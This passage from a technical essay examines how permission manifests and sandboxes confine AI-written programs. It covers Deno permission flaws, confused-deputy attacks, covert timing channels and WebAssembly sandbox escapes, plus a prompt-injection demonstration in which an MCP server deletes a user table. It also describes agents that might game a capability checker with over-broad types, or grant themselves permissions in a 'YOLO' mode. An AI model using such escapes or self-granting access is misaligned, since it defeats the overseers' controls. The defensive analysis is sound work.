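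Edmondson (2026) goes further in *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans*, arguing that if AI will write all code, and some languages suit it better than others, then a language made for AI is inevitable. That doesn't quite follow, because the best language for AI could be an existing one with a stricter checker, which is roughly what Scala's safe mode is.

TACIT's results are the best evidence that models can cope with an unfamiliar language. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the Scala programs needed another attempt after a compiler error, and those usually needed only one or two. Many of the errors were unrelated to capabilities, such as mishandling the dollar sign, which has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, since the ones tested are no longer the strongest available.

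However, most of this evidence is about Scala, which models have seen often, rather than about capture sets. The published τ²-bench functions, such as the one for canceling a flight reservation, have no capture sets in their signatures. SWE-bench Lite is more relevant because its agents used the tracked functions for files and commands, and their score fell slightly. The AgentDojo instructions also needed long explanations of the wrapper and its pitfalls, and Aver supplies a similar guide for models.

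As with AgentBound's manifests, a declaration that is too narrow causes a failure, while one that is too broad does not. An agent struggling with an unfamiliar checker could learn to write `=>` instead of a precise capture set, or `! [Http]` instead of `! [Http.post]`, which would lower its retry rate. The TACIT experiments counted retries and secret leaks, but not how often models chose a broader type than the code needed.

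## How authority escapes the manifest

The exporter's three-line manifest protects the company only if the exporter can't do anything the manifest doesn't declare. In *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2025) split this condition into two requirements. Every sensitive operation must have a permission check, and code must not be able to perform an operation until the user grants the permission that guards it. They tested Deno and found that it failed both. Deno has since closed several of the gaps. In *Secure by Default?*, an article from the research center where AlHamdan and Staicu did the work, Theobald (2026) concludes that Deno is more secure than Node.js but not automatically secure.

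### Programs and libraries outside the sandbox

Deno checks permissions in its JavaScript layer, so they don't restrict other programs or native libraries. A program that the exporter starts sends its requests straight to the operating system, which gives it all the access of the user's account. A native library (compiled machine code that a program loads) runs in the same process but can also call the operating system directly.

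A line such as "may start `git`" is hard to judge because it grants whatever someone can make `git` do. Deno's *Security and permissions* warns against letting a program start a shell or another copy of Deno, since the new copy can have every permission. Two lines that seem limited separately can also give full access when combined. For example, a program that may start a tool and write to the folder containing it can replace the tool with its own code and run that code.

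Programs with no malicious code can be at risk too. Deno has a function that runs a command through the shell, and it must mark the command's inputs so that the shell treats them as plain text. According to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, Deno 2.7.0 and 2.7.1 marked some inputs wrongly, so anyone who controlled those inputs could run other commands. Version 2.7.2 corrected the flaw, which had bypassed an earlier fix for a similar problem. If an exporter had passed suppliers' names to a command through this function, a supplier could have run programs on the company's machine.

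The operating system can close this gap, because programs and native libraries both depend on it for access to files and the network. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added a *capability mode* to FreeBSD, a Unix system. A program that enters this mode can't leave it, and every program it starts is in the same mode. The system then refuses requests that use machine-wide names, such as full file paths and network addresses. The program can use only the files, folders and connections it already holds or another program passes to it. Each comes with specific rights, chosen from a set of about 60. Adapting the network tool tcpdump took around ten lines of code, and adapting the Chromium browser, which already ran as several separate processes, took around 100.

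AlHamdan and Staicu cite similar work on Linux by Abbadini and colleagues, who used the kernel features Landlock and eBPF to restrict the programs that Deno starts. In either system, somebody has to decide what the second program may do, so the exporter's reviewer would have another policy to read. Native libraries are harder to confine because they share the exporter's memory. The operating system can stop a library from opening the payroll folder, but not from reading invoices the exporter has loaded.

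### Code that arrives after approval

After a person approves the manifest, a program can download more code, or generate code as text, and then run it. Deno's permissions still limit this code, but a person who reads the original source won't find it there.

Loading code can also violate the manifest directly, because downloading the code requires a network request. When AlHamdan and Staicu studied Deno, it fetched modules named in ordinary import statements from any web address without checking the network permission. Because a web address can contain data, an attacker could put a different address in each victim's copy of a package and learn whenever that victim ran it.

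The researchers also built a more serious attack using a program that could read and write files but had no network permission. On its first run, the program changed its own source code to import a module from an address that contained the text of the machine's password file. On the second run, Deno requested that address, which sent the text to the attacker. The exporter couldn't do this because it is allowed to write only to the summary file.

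Deno's documentation described unchecked imports as part of the design. AlHamdan and Staicu reported the attack in early 2023 and discussed remedies with the Deno team. When the team stopped replying, the two turned to a company that specializes in disclosing vulnerabilities. The company issued a security advisory, and Deno agreed to limit such imports to trusted hosts.

Combining a lockfile with a ban on loading new modules leaves code fewer ways to gain authority that the manifest doesn't declare. A WebAssembly module also can't turn data in its memory into new instructions without the host's help.

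### Permissions that include other permissions

AlHamdan and Staicu use the term *shadow permissions* for permissions that a user unknowingly grants along with another one. Linux presents some information about running programs as files, so a Deno program with permission to read every file could read environment variables and details of the machine's memory, although Deno has separate permissions for both. Permission to write every file was worse, because a program could alter a script that runs when the machine starts, or replace the user's browser, and the new code would later run outside the sandbox.

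Deno's *Permissions* describes newer protections, such as requiring a program to have the environment permission before it can follow a link to the file that contains a process's environment variables. AlHamdan and Staicu recommend blocking access to sensitive system files more generally, as Android does with an additional layer of file protection. A reviewer should still treat permission to write any file as permission to do anything the user can do.

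A missing check can have a similar effect. *JLSEC-2026-1166* (2026), an entry in a security database for the Julia programming language, describes a Deno function that loads settings from a file. The function checked that the program was allowed to read the file, but then wrote the settings into the program's environment even if the user had denied access to environment variables. Deno 2.8.1 fixed this. A reviewer couldn't have found the problem in a manifest or a capability diff, because the mistake was in Deno.

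### Names that lead somewhere else

A manifest lists names, but a program acts on the files and machines those names refer to. Anyone who can change what a name refers to can change what the manifest permits.

Symbolic links are the best-known example. According to Julia's *JLSEC-2026-99* (2026), Deno up to version 1.14.0 let a program with write access to particular files create a link and use it to reach any folder. Deno has since restricted the creation of links, but AlHamdan and Staicu showed that this isn't enough, because a project can already contain one. In their example, a user downloads a project and gives it access only to its cache folder, which contains a link to the disk's root directory. The program can then read or write any file the user can.

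This finding led to a high-severity advisory. Deno now has extra checks for links to sensitive system folders, but a link from the invoices folder to a payroll file would still work. An AI agent that writes a project can normally create links in it, so the exporter's reviewer would also have to check the invoices folder for links.

macOS treats some differently spelled file names as the same file, but Deno compared the names byte by byte. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-655* (2026) explains that a program could therefore reach a forbidden file by using another spelling. Deno fixed the flaw in version 2.7.14. The flaw affected lists of forbidden files, which are riskier than lists of permitted ones because Deno allows access when it doesn't recognize a spelling, whereas with a list of permitted files it refuses access and somebody will probably notice.

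Host names have a similar weakness, because the internet's naming system, DNS, translates them into numerical addresses. Julia's advisory *Deno* (2026) describes a flaw in which Deno checked a host's name against the user's blocklist but didn't check its address, so an attacker could reach a blocked machine by registering a new name for it. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Deno package* lists the same omission in WebSockets, another way of connecting to a server. AlHamdan and Staicu note that an attacker could also get around a list of permitted hosts by persuading a user to permit a harmless-looking domain and then pointing it at a machine inside the user's network.

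For files, the main remedy is to open the folder once and give the program a reference to it, as WASI does with preopened directories. The runtime or operating system must then keep later requests inside that folder. Capsicum rejects full paths and any path that contains "..", the Unix name for a parent folder. Watson and colleagues explain that blocking ".." only at the top of the permitted folder would not be enough, because two cooperating programs could rearrange the folders during a request so that the check always passed. They chose the stricter rule even though it also blocks some harmless paths.

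### Programs that act for weaker callers

A program can stay within its manifest and still help another program exceed its own. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied this on Android. *Permission re-delegation* occurs when an app with a permission, acting as a confused deputy, performs a protected task for an app that lacks the permission.

The researchers examined 16 system apps and 856 popular apps from the Android Market. Of the 872 apps, 320 (37%) had significant permissions and accepted requests from other apps without requiring the caller to hold a permission. These apps were at risk, though not necessarily vulnerable, because some might have checked their callers at runtime. The researchers therefore inspected 50 apps with public interfaces and found that only one used such a check to protect the kinds of interface they were studying.

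They then searched the system apps for paths from a public interface to a protected operation, and built working attacks using 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. Android's Settings app, for example, accepted the same messages from any other app as from its own on-screen buttons, so an app with no permissions could turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

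A user who inspected the attacking app's permissions would have found nothing suspicious. Someone inspecting the Settings app might have noticed its public interface, which Android apps list in their manifests. The exporter could create the same problem if its developers later let other programs ask it to post totals. A program with no network permission could then change the company's accounts through the exporter. The reviewer would need to know which programs may call the exporter, as well as what the exporter may use.

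Felt and colleagues proposed a defense called IPC Inspection, which works in the operating system. When one app sends a request to another, the system reduces the receiving app's permissions to those that both apps hold. If D is the receiving app, R is the requester and P is a set of permissions:

P(D) after the request = P(D) before the request ∩ P(R)

Suppose D may use the network and send text messages, while R may use only the network. After receiving R's request, D may use only the network, so R can't make it send a text message. The system usually starts a separate copy of D to handle the request, so the copy the user is working with is unaffected.

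This blocked all the attacks in the study. But an app may have to request every permission its helpers need, even ones it never uses itself, which makes its manifest broader. The researchers suggested asking the user for temporary approval instead. Their design also leaves permissions unchanged when an app receives a reply, so a malicious reply could still lead a more powerful app to do something harmful.

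Passing capabilities, as Hardy recommended for the Tymshare compiler, also works only if programmers use it properly. The helper could require each caller to supply a capability for the task, but Felt and colleagues point out that a badly written helper could ignore that capability and use its own.

### Keys and logged-in accounts

A manifest can control whether a program reads a password or key, but what the program can do with it depends on the service that issued it. Deno's documentation gives `--allow-env="AWS_*"` as an example of a limited permission. It covers every environment variable whose name starts with `AWS_`, which can include the keys to an Amazon cloud account. A reviewer can't tell from the manifest whether a program that can also contact Amazon could only read one folder or could delete everything the company stores there, because that depends on the account's settings.

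A generated program can sometimes use a developer's account without reading a key. If it is allowed to run `git`, and the developer has saved a `git` login on that machine, it may be able to change every project that the developer can change. Deno's file permissions also cover connections to Unix sockets, special files through which a program can send requests to another running program. If a permitted folder contains the socket of a program that is logged in to an account, the generated program may be able to use that login too.

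Enforcement can also fail. Julia's *Deno_jll*, a list of known Deno flaws, includes one where a function returned every environment variable, even those the user had explicitly denied.

AI agents often have access to many credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four assistants that run on users' own machines, including OpenClaw. Such assistants need keys for AI services and logins for the accounts they manage. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-handling code could also interfere with the file access controls. If one of these assistants starts a program without a separate sandbox, that program may have access to the same logins.

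The best remedy is to give the program its own key, with the fewest permissions and shortest lifetime possible, and to run it under an account with no saved logins. Keeping the key outside the sandbox, as Deno Sandbox does, prevents the program from copying the key but not from misusing it. A useful manifest entry would therefore include both the key's name and what it permits, such as "post one total a day".

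### Side channels and covert channels

Android apps have also obtained protected data without asking another app to misuse its permission. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways. In a *side channel*, the system reveals protected data through a route that the permission check doesn't cover. In a *covert channel*, an app that has permission to read the data secretly passes it to one that doesn't.

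Reardon and colleagues ran apps in a monitored environment and looked for any that sent protected data over the network without having permission to read it. They then examined the code to learn how those apps had obtained the data. They found a small number of channels in active use among apps from the Google Play Store. One app took the user's location from information stored in photographs, and others shared a phone's identifying number through a file in common storage. A company could test AI-written programs in a similar way by placing fake secrets on a test machine and checking whether any leave it. This can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the program obtained the data, though a program could encode a secret to avoid detection.

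Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the service's owner. The service might write the data to a file or send it in a message, and access checks can block both. It might also hide information in a legitimate output, such as the customer's bill. Lampson used the term "covert" for channels that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could detect the pattern by measuring how fast its own work runs.

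The exporter could leak information through the time it posts its nightly total, if an attacker could see when the totals arrived. If it chose between two times, it could send one bit a night, and a 128-bit key would take 128 nights. If it chose among 1,024 seconds, spread over about 17 minutes, it could send log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits a night and finish in 13 nights. The channel is too slow for stealing a customer database but fast enough for a key.

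*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* excludes all such channels from TACIT's guarantees, including leaks based on whether a program finishes. A company can reduce these leaks by posting totals at a fixed time, keeping untrusted programs on separate machines and denying them precise clocks. Removing them all is very hard because almost any shared resource can carry a signal.

### Flaws in the sandbox

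All these protections depend on the sandbox working as designed. WebAssembly has a simple and strict design, but its runtimes still contain bugs. In 2026, AI tools found many of them.

In *All the Bugs They Found*, the developer ziggy42 (2026) describes Epsilon, a small WebAssembly runtime of about 11,000 lines of code. It uses none of the complicated techniques that make larger runtimes fast, and it is tested extensively with WebAssembly's official test suite. AI agents still found more than 20 vulnerabilities in it. Most could only crash the runtime or make it unavailable, but a handful let a malicious module escape its isolation and reach another module's private data or functions.

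Epsilon, a small runtime, checks each module before running it and then relies on that check. While a module runs, Epsilon stores function references as ordinary numbers. In one escape, a reference that should have been empty instead identified another module's private function. This broke the basic rule of capability systems that code can't make up references. The developer has fixed the bug. A small runtime is easier to review, but one wrong assumption can still undermine its isolation.

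Larger runtimes have also had serious flaws. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the Wasmtime team spent three weeks searching the runtime with AI tools and found 11 security flaws, including two critical ones that could let a program escape the sandbox. Together with one flaw reported by a user, this led to three times as many advisories as Wasmtime had published in all of 2025. Three of the flaws were in the code that passes text across the boundary between components, the same kind of boundary that would separate the exporter from its invoice parser.

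One of the critical flaws was in a part of Wasmtime's compiler that researchers had mathematically verified. The developers later changed the compiler without updating the model used for verification. When they updated the model, the verifier detected the flaw. So a proof of safety helps only if it covers the version that a company uses. Neither critical flaw affected the combination of compiler and processor that production systems have used most.

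The search found nothing new after the second week, which suggests that the tools had found most of what they could, but newer models may find more. Attackers can use similar tools, so companies need to install fixes quickly. The fixes also don't cover mistakes in how a sandbox connects to other software. A talk at the hacker camp WHY2025 showed that a WebAssembly module running inside JavaScript could use an obscure feature to run any JavaScript code, even though it had only a limited set of imports. The specifications permit this behavior, so even a runtime without bugs would have allowed it.

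An AI agent is unlikely to write code that escapes a sandbox by accident. Sandbox flaws matter mainly when the code is malicious or an attacker controls its input. In that case, a second barrier such as a virtual machine helps, because an attacker usually has to find a flaw in both barriers.

### Which layer can close each gap

| Leak | Language | Runtime | Operating system | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
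| Other programs | Can withhold the function that starts them | Can refuse to start them | Can apply limits to every program started | Whatever the second program's policy allows |
| Native libraries | Can ban them | Can refuse to load them | Can restrict their access to files and the network | Access to everything in the program's memory |
| Code loaded later | Can ban it | Can permit only recorded modules | Can block downloads | Code built from text, unless the language bans it |
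| Permissions that include others | Can offer narrower operations | Can add checks for sensitive files | Can protect those files separately | Combinations that nobody anticipated |
| Misleading names | Can use references instead of names | Can check where names lead | Can keep requests inside a folder | Changes to where a permitted host name leads |
| Requests from weaker programs | Can let callers supply capabilities | Can check callers | Can reduce the helper's permissions | Malicious replies and helpers on other machines |
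| Keys and logins | Can wrap a key in a narrower operation | Can keep keys outside the sandbox | Can provide an account without saved logins | Everything the service lets the key do |
| Side and covert channels | Can restrict access to clocks | Can fix the timing of outputs | Can separate programs | Slow leaks through shared resources |
| Sandbox flaws | Can prevent some memory errors in the runtime | Needs prompt fixes | Can add a second barrier | Undiscovered flaws in both barriers |

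## Manifests that ask for too much or declare too little

Even a perfect sandbox enforces only the manifest it receives, so the manifest also has to match the capabilities the code uses. Researchers usually check this by comparing D, the set of capabilities a program declares, with U, the set its code uses. *Over-request* is D \ U, the capabilities the program declares but doesn't use. *Under-declaration* is U \ D, the capabilities it uses but doesn't declare.

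This comparison leaves out N, the capabilities that the task needs. Suppose an AI agent delivers this version of the exporter:

| Capability | Declared (D) | Used (U) | Needed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the summary file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact the accounting host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read environment variables | Yes | No | No |
| Start a PDF converter | No | Yes | Yes |
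| Contact a usage-statistics host | Yes | Yes | No |

The only capability declared but not used (D \ U) is access to the environment variables, and the only one used but not declared (U \ D) is running the PDF converter. Deno would refuse to start the converter the first time a supplier sent a PDF, which would expose the missing permission. The unused permission would cause no error.

The statistics host is in both D and U, so a tool that compares the manifest with the code would find nothing wrong. A reviewer can object to it only by knowing that the company asked for an invoice exporter and never asked for usage statistics. Broad labels such as Capslock's NETWORK would also hide excess.

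### What Android developers asked for

Android has the longest record of declared permissions. Each app lists its permissions in a manifest, and the system blocks protected operations that need a permission not on the list. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that finds permissions an app requests but doesn't use.

The researchers first had to find out which permission each Android function required, because the official documentation gave this for only 78 functions. They modified Android 2.2 to record every permission check, then ran automated tests that called its functions with many inputs. Some functions worked only after other calls or with unusual inputs, so the researchers edited their tests by hand. To confirm a result, they ran the test with and without the permission. They tested 85% of Android's functions and found 1,259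 that checked a permission. They also found that the documentation was wrong about six of the 78 functions it covered.

Stowaway looks for these functions in a compiled app, lists the permissions they require and compares the list with the manifest. The researchers ran it on 940 apps and checked its results by hand for 40 of them. It had flagged 18 of the 40 as over-privileged, meaning that they requested at least one permission they didn't use, and had identified 42 unnecessary permissions. The manual check found that three of the 42 were necessary and that 17 of the 18 apps were over-privileged.

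Among the other 900 apps, Stowaway flagged 323, or 36%. Some of the 900 chose which functions to call while running, in ways the tool couldn't follow. Among the 795 apps without that problem, it flagged 32.7%, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms. Of the flagged apps in this group, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Felt and colleagues traced many of the extra permissions to confusion:

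- Developers mixed up similar names. Of the apps that unnecessarily requested permission to view the Wi-Fi state, 71% did need the similarly named permission for the network state.
- They requested permissions for work that another app did for them. Of the apps that didn't need the camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it.
- They copied wrong advice from message boards.
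- They left in permissions from testing or from old versions of Android.

Android also gave developers a reason to request permissions they did not yet need. An update that requested more permissions would not install automatically, so a developer who expected to need a permission later could avoid interrupting automatic updates by requesting it at the start.

The results are fairly encouraging about developers' intentions, since developers who didn't care about least privilege would probably have requested far more permissions. But Stowaway measured D \ U, the permissions an app declares but doesn't use, so it treated a flashlight app's location permission as justified if the app used it to collect the user's location. It also treated permissions as justified if they were used only in code that never runs.

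### Permissions accumulate

A manifest that starts with only the permissions it needs may later ask for more. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed 237 popular Android apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years of each app's history. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android itself explained fewer than 2% of these events, so developers were mostly choosing to ask for more.

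Using Stowaway, Wei and colleagues found that 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged as they added permissions. Another 25.2% were over-privileged from the start and stayed so, while 11.6% improved. Some of these results may be false alarms, because Stowaway's list of required permissions came from Android 2.2 and the study included apps for later versions.

More recently, Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, analyzed 9,875 apps with at least 10 million downloads each and flagged 1,952 (19.8%) for declaring permissions that their code didn't use. They checked 30 flagged apps by hand and confirmed 23, which suggests a true figure nearer 15%, plus any cases the tool missed. This is lower than Stowaway's figure of one-third, but the studies used different apps and tools, and the newer analysis often ran out of time on large apps, so the lower figure doesn't show that developers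 have become more careful. Of the flagged apps, 248 still requested a permission that Android had deprecated in version 5.0, more than a decade earlier.

Broad categories can also hide added permissions from users. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, later versions of the app can gain others in it without asking again. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) reports that 381,026 of 2,244,575 apps with more than one version, or 17%, had gained permissions this way. A capability diff that used labels as broad as these groups would have shown none of these additions.

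### Wildcards and database accounts

Cloud developers can request hundreds of unnecessary permissions with a single wildcard character, whereas Android developers typically requested one too many. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications built from small functions that Amazon's cloud runs on demand. Each application came with a policy listing what its functions could do to stored files, databases and other services. Their tool found the cloud operations in the code, worked out which permissions they required and compared these with the policy.

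It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards caused most of the gap, so the average reflects the worst policies more than a typical one. The entry `s3:*`, for example, grants all 106 operations on Amazon's file storage, including deletion. In 18.8% of the applications, an attacker could use the unnecessary permissions to gain more power.

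Functions that shared one policy had even more permissions they didn't need. In one task-management program, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, though each function needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Across the study, applications with a separate policy for each function had 3.6 times the permissions they needed, while those with one shared policy had 96 times.

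Amazon also supplies ready-made policies that it can change later. In December 2021 it accidentally gave one of them permission to read stored files, when it had meant to allow access only to information about those files. If a manifest refers to such a policy by name, the permissions it requests can change while its text stays the same, so a tool that compares the text would show no difference.

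Database accounts can make even a tight manifest misleading. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that give AI agents access to databases. They sorted operations into three access levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. They then compared the level each server's setup instructions requested with the highest level its code used.

The instructions specified too high a privilege level in 207 cases (81.5%). Forty-seven specified root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those were for servers that contained only commands to read and add data. One recommended a superuser account for code that read three tables of information about the database.

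In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave a server meant only for reports an account with administrator rights, then planted hostile text in the material the agent was working from. The server deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database allowed it because the account was valid. A manifest that permitted only a connection to that database would still have been accurate.

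The 81.5% figure could be too high, because some servers let the AI model write its own database commands, and the researchers counted only commands visible in the code. It could also be too low, because with only three levels, an account that can read every table counts as having no excess access even if its server reads only one.

### When declarations restrict nothing

Android apps also declare too little. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found that the code of shopping apps required an average of 7.74 permissions missing from their manifests, often because of outside libraries. Android refuses such requests, so the omission can break a feature but gives the app no extra power.

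The result is different when nothing enforces the declaration. An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. The skill runs with whatever access the agent already has. Its author can list tools in the header of the instructions. This list pre-approves the tools, although it looks like a manifest. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all the others available.

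Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They could read the headers of 6,061, of which only 770, or 12.7%, declared any tools. They compared those declarations with what each skill's files showed it could do:

| Declaration | Skills | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the skill can do | 300 | 39% |
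| Lists something the skill does not do | 147 | 19% |
| Both | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

Of the 770 declarations, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do. Skill authors most often left out running shell commands and contacting the network, and the permission they most often requested unnecessarily was reading files. A reviewer would particularly want to know about access to passwords and keys, but the header has no way to declare it, so the comparison excludes it.

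A marketplace where more skills declare something doesn't necessarily have more accurate declarations. On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills declared something, but 88% of those declarations were understated. On skillsmp, 9.9% of skills declared something, and 31% of those declarations were understated.

An AI model judged what each skill could do by reading all its files. The researchers also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Among those with declarations, 91 used a capability that the header could have listed, and 54 of those used at least one that the header didn't list. This supports the main finding, but one short run shows little of what a skill can do. The researchers' company built the scanner, and no outside party has checked its labels. The sample also left out the most and least popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

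Pandey and colleagues attribute the understatement to how the header works. A skill can use tools it hasn't listed, so its author loses almost nothing by leaving them out, whereas an Android developer soon discovers an omission because the app can't use a permission it hasn't requested. This explanation is convincing but incomplete. Both marketplaces use the same header, so it can't explain why one did so much worse than the other.

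An author might deliberately leave shell commands off a pre-approval list so that the user has to confirm each one, which is the cautious choice. The 304 skills that listed too much are arguably more worrying, because their headers remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. The omissions matter if a reviewer reads the header as a complete list of what the skill can do. The proposal therefore has to start with enforcement, and the remaining problem is then manifests that ask for too much.

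### Excess that depends on the task

A single manifest can be tight for a program with one job, but not for a program with many, because it has to cover all of them. If Nₚ is the set of capabilities request p needs, a manifest that works for every request must contain the union of all the Nₚ. For any single request, everything in that union outside Nₚ is excess.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a skill that analyzes code repositories. One user asks it to include details of the machine and send the report to a server, so the skill has to read local settings and use the network. Another asks only for a local summary of risky changes. If the skill still reads the settings, which may contain keys, and sends the report, it does far more than the second user asked.

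They therefore define excess for each action and request. An action *a* is over-privileged for request *p* if the request doesn't authorize it or if the task doesn't need it:

Over(a, p) = ¬Authorized(a, p) ∨ Unnecessary(a, p)

An action is unnecessary if the skill can complete the task without it. By this definition, contacting the exporter's statistics host is unnecessary, even though the host is not in D \ U. Nobody asked for usage statistics, and the totals would still reach the accounting system if the company removed the statistics code.

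To apply the definition, SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, picks out suspicious ones and generates user requests that would lead to each. It then runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once with the suspicious action disabled. Language models judge whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

On 200 skills the researchers had labeled by hand, SkillScope scored 94.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Across 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it confirmed excess actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. One of these, "deep-work", was supposed to record periods of concentrated work and draw a chart. It also told the agent to send the report to a Telegram account, along with the machine's network settings and command history.

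This test can be too strict. Suppose the exporter kept an audit log that nobody had requested. Removing the log would leave the totals unchanged, so SkillScope could classify it as excess even though the company's accountants would want it. The test also covers only the requests that the tool generates, and its models may misjudge some of them.

Wu and colleagues keep the excess actions, because another user may need them, but rewrite the skill so that each action runs only when the request calls for it. The change cut excess actions by 88.6% in their tests, and every legitimate task still succeeded. But some of the new conditions are written instructions, which an agent could misread or ignore. A stronger version would give the agent a separate manifest for each request and have a sandbox enforce it.

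### When the AI writes both the code and the manifest

If one agent writes both the exporter and its manifest, a match between them is weak evidence that either fits the task. Suppose the agent takes "report the totals" to mean that the exporter should also email them to managers. It would add the email code and declare the mail server. The manifest would then list exactly the capabilities the code uses, so comparing the two would not reveal the misunderstanding. A human developer can make the same mistake, but is more likely to have talked to the people who wanted the program.

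Some of the causes of excessive permissions that Felt and colleagues found should matter less for AI. An agent can look up every function it calls, run a checker after each change and narrow the manifest, however tedious that is. But it has also learned from public code and message boards that contain excessive permissions.

Few studies have measured over-broad permissions in AI-written configuration. In one small test, Liao and Xing asked three models and the coding tool Cursor to write Android apps from 30 descriptions. Each produced between two and five cases of unused permissions, but none when the request included the researchers' guidelines on collecting less data. Adding the guidelines is easy and appears to work, although they covered the same mistakes that the test looked for, and the apps were much simpler than most commercial ones.

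The largest set of real changes comes from Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*. They studied pull requests that changed *infrastructure as code*, the files that specify which machines, networks and permissions a cloud provider should set up. They separated changes submitted openly by AI agents from those submitted under a person's name with traces of an agent in the code's history. They used models to label the changes, then corrected the totals using a hand-checked sample.

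The study found that 9.8% of changes by people broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% of changes agents submitted openly and 14.2% of agent changes submitted under a person's name. The uncertainty was too large to establish that the groups differed. The study also did not measure whether the broader permissions were excessive, and a new feature may well need a new permission. Still, when agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their changes broadened permissions. A company that wanted people to read only some of its agents' infrastructure changes could reasonably start with these additions.

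AI-written access rules provide more direct evidence of excess. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written policies into Rego, a language for access rules, in a single attempt. Of the policies that limited access to a record's owner, 60% lost that condition in translation. In the paper's example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule for every nurse. The new rule is valid Rego and runs without an error, so checking that it compiles wouldn't reveal the problem.

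This was the baseline for a method the paper proposes, and a model that could test and revise its work would probably do better. But the same mistake is easy to make in manifests. A company might ask for access to this month's invoices and get a manifest that allows the whole folder. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a similar error, in which a model asked to allow access to project files writes `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. The first pattern also matches any other folder whose name begins with "project-".

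These studies don't settle how often an agent's manifest for its own program asks for more than the task needs. AgentBound's generated manifests had more omissions than unnecessary entries, but its models were describing servers that already existed. An agent that is also trying to get its own code to work has more reason to ask for too much.

### Three ways to tighten a manifest

One approach is to start with an empty manifest and add a capability each time the program fails without it, so every entry can be traced to a specific failure. The exporter would fail when it tried to open the invoices folder, someone would allow that folder, and this would repeat until the program worked. The exporter would never get access to the environment variables in the earlier example, because it never tries to read them.

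As with a manifest recorded from a run, a rare event such as the first PDF invoice can still cause a failure later. How the agent responds to a failure also matters. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes access controls for AI agents, describes four ways an agent can handle a refusal. The more cautious options include asking the user for the permission or skipping the action. In the least cautious, which the paper calls YOLO, the agent adds the permission itself and tries again. The paper describes this mode as not secure at all, apart from keeping a record. An agent in that mode would also approve the statistics host, since the code fails without it. Starting from nothing brings D close to U, but it brings D close to N only if someone asks why the program needs each addition.

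The opposite approach starts with a broad manifest and removes whatever the code doesn't use. This suits existing programs. In the task-management example, Yeboah-Duako and Datta's tool could cut each function's permissions from six to one without running the program.

But automatic trimming can break programs. Seven of the 30 Android apps that Liao and Xing checked did use the permissions their tool had flagged, so removing those permissions could have disabled a feature. Someone also has to repeat the trimming as the code changes, or permissions will accumulate as they did on Android. Like the first approach, trimming can't detect when code uses a capability for something nobody wanted.

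A separate party can detect it by writing the manifest from the task instead of the code. For the exporter, this would take a person a few minutes. The request mentions invoices, a summary and the accounting system, which give the manifest its three lines. The agent then has to write code that stays within them. If it adds usage statistics, the runtime blocks the connection, and the agent has to drop the feature or ask for permission. The prepared environment in TACIT's contracts example works the same way.

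Ma and colleagues' system, also called MAP, does this for databases. Whoever installs an MCP server sets its limit at reading, changing or administering data. MAP runs outside the server and blocks any command above that limit, even if the database account would allow it. This added an average of 28 microseconds to each query and reduced median query throughput by 13.6%. MAP needs no changes to the server or the database, but a server with read permission can still read the wrong table.

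The separate party could also be another AI model. *Reparo* (2026) describes a system that writes access policies without relying on the project's existing policy, which may contain errors. The system also uses a model to generate tests for the new policy, but according to the paper, those tests may be wrong. Two copies of the same model may misread a request in the same way, so a different model, or a person for the most important programs, would be a better check.

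Whoever writes the manifest in advance will sometimes leave out something the program needs. In the earlier example, the person who wrote the three lines might not have known that some suppliers send PDFs. The agent would then have to ask for the converter, and somebody would have to decide whether to allow it. That takes time, but the request is small and comes with a reason the person can check, for example by looking for PDFs in the invoices folder.

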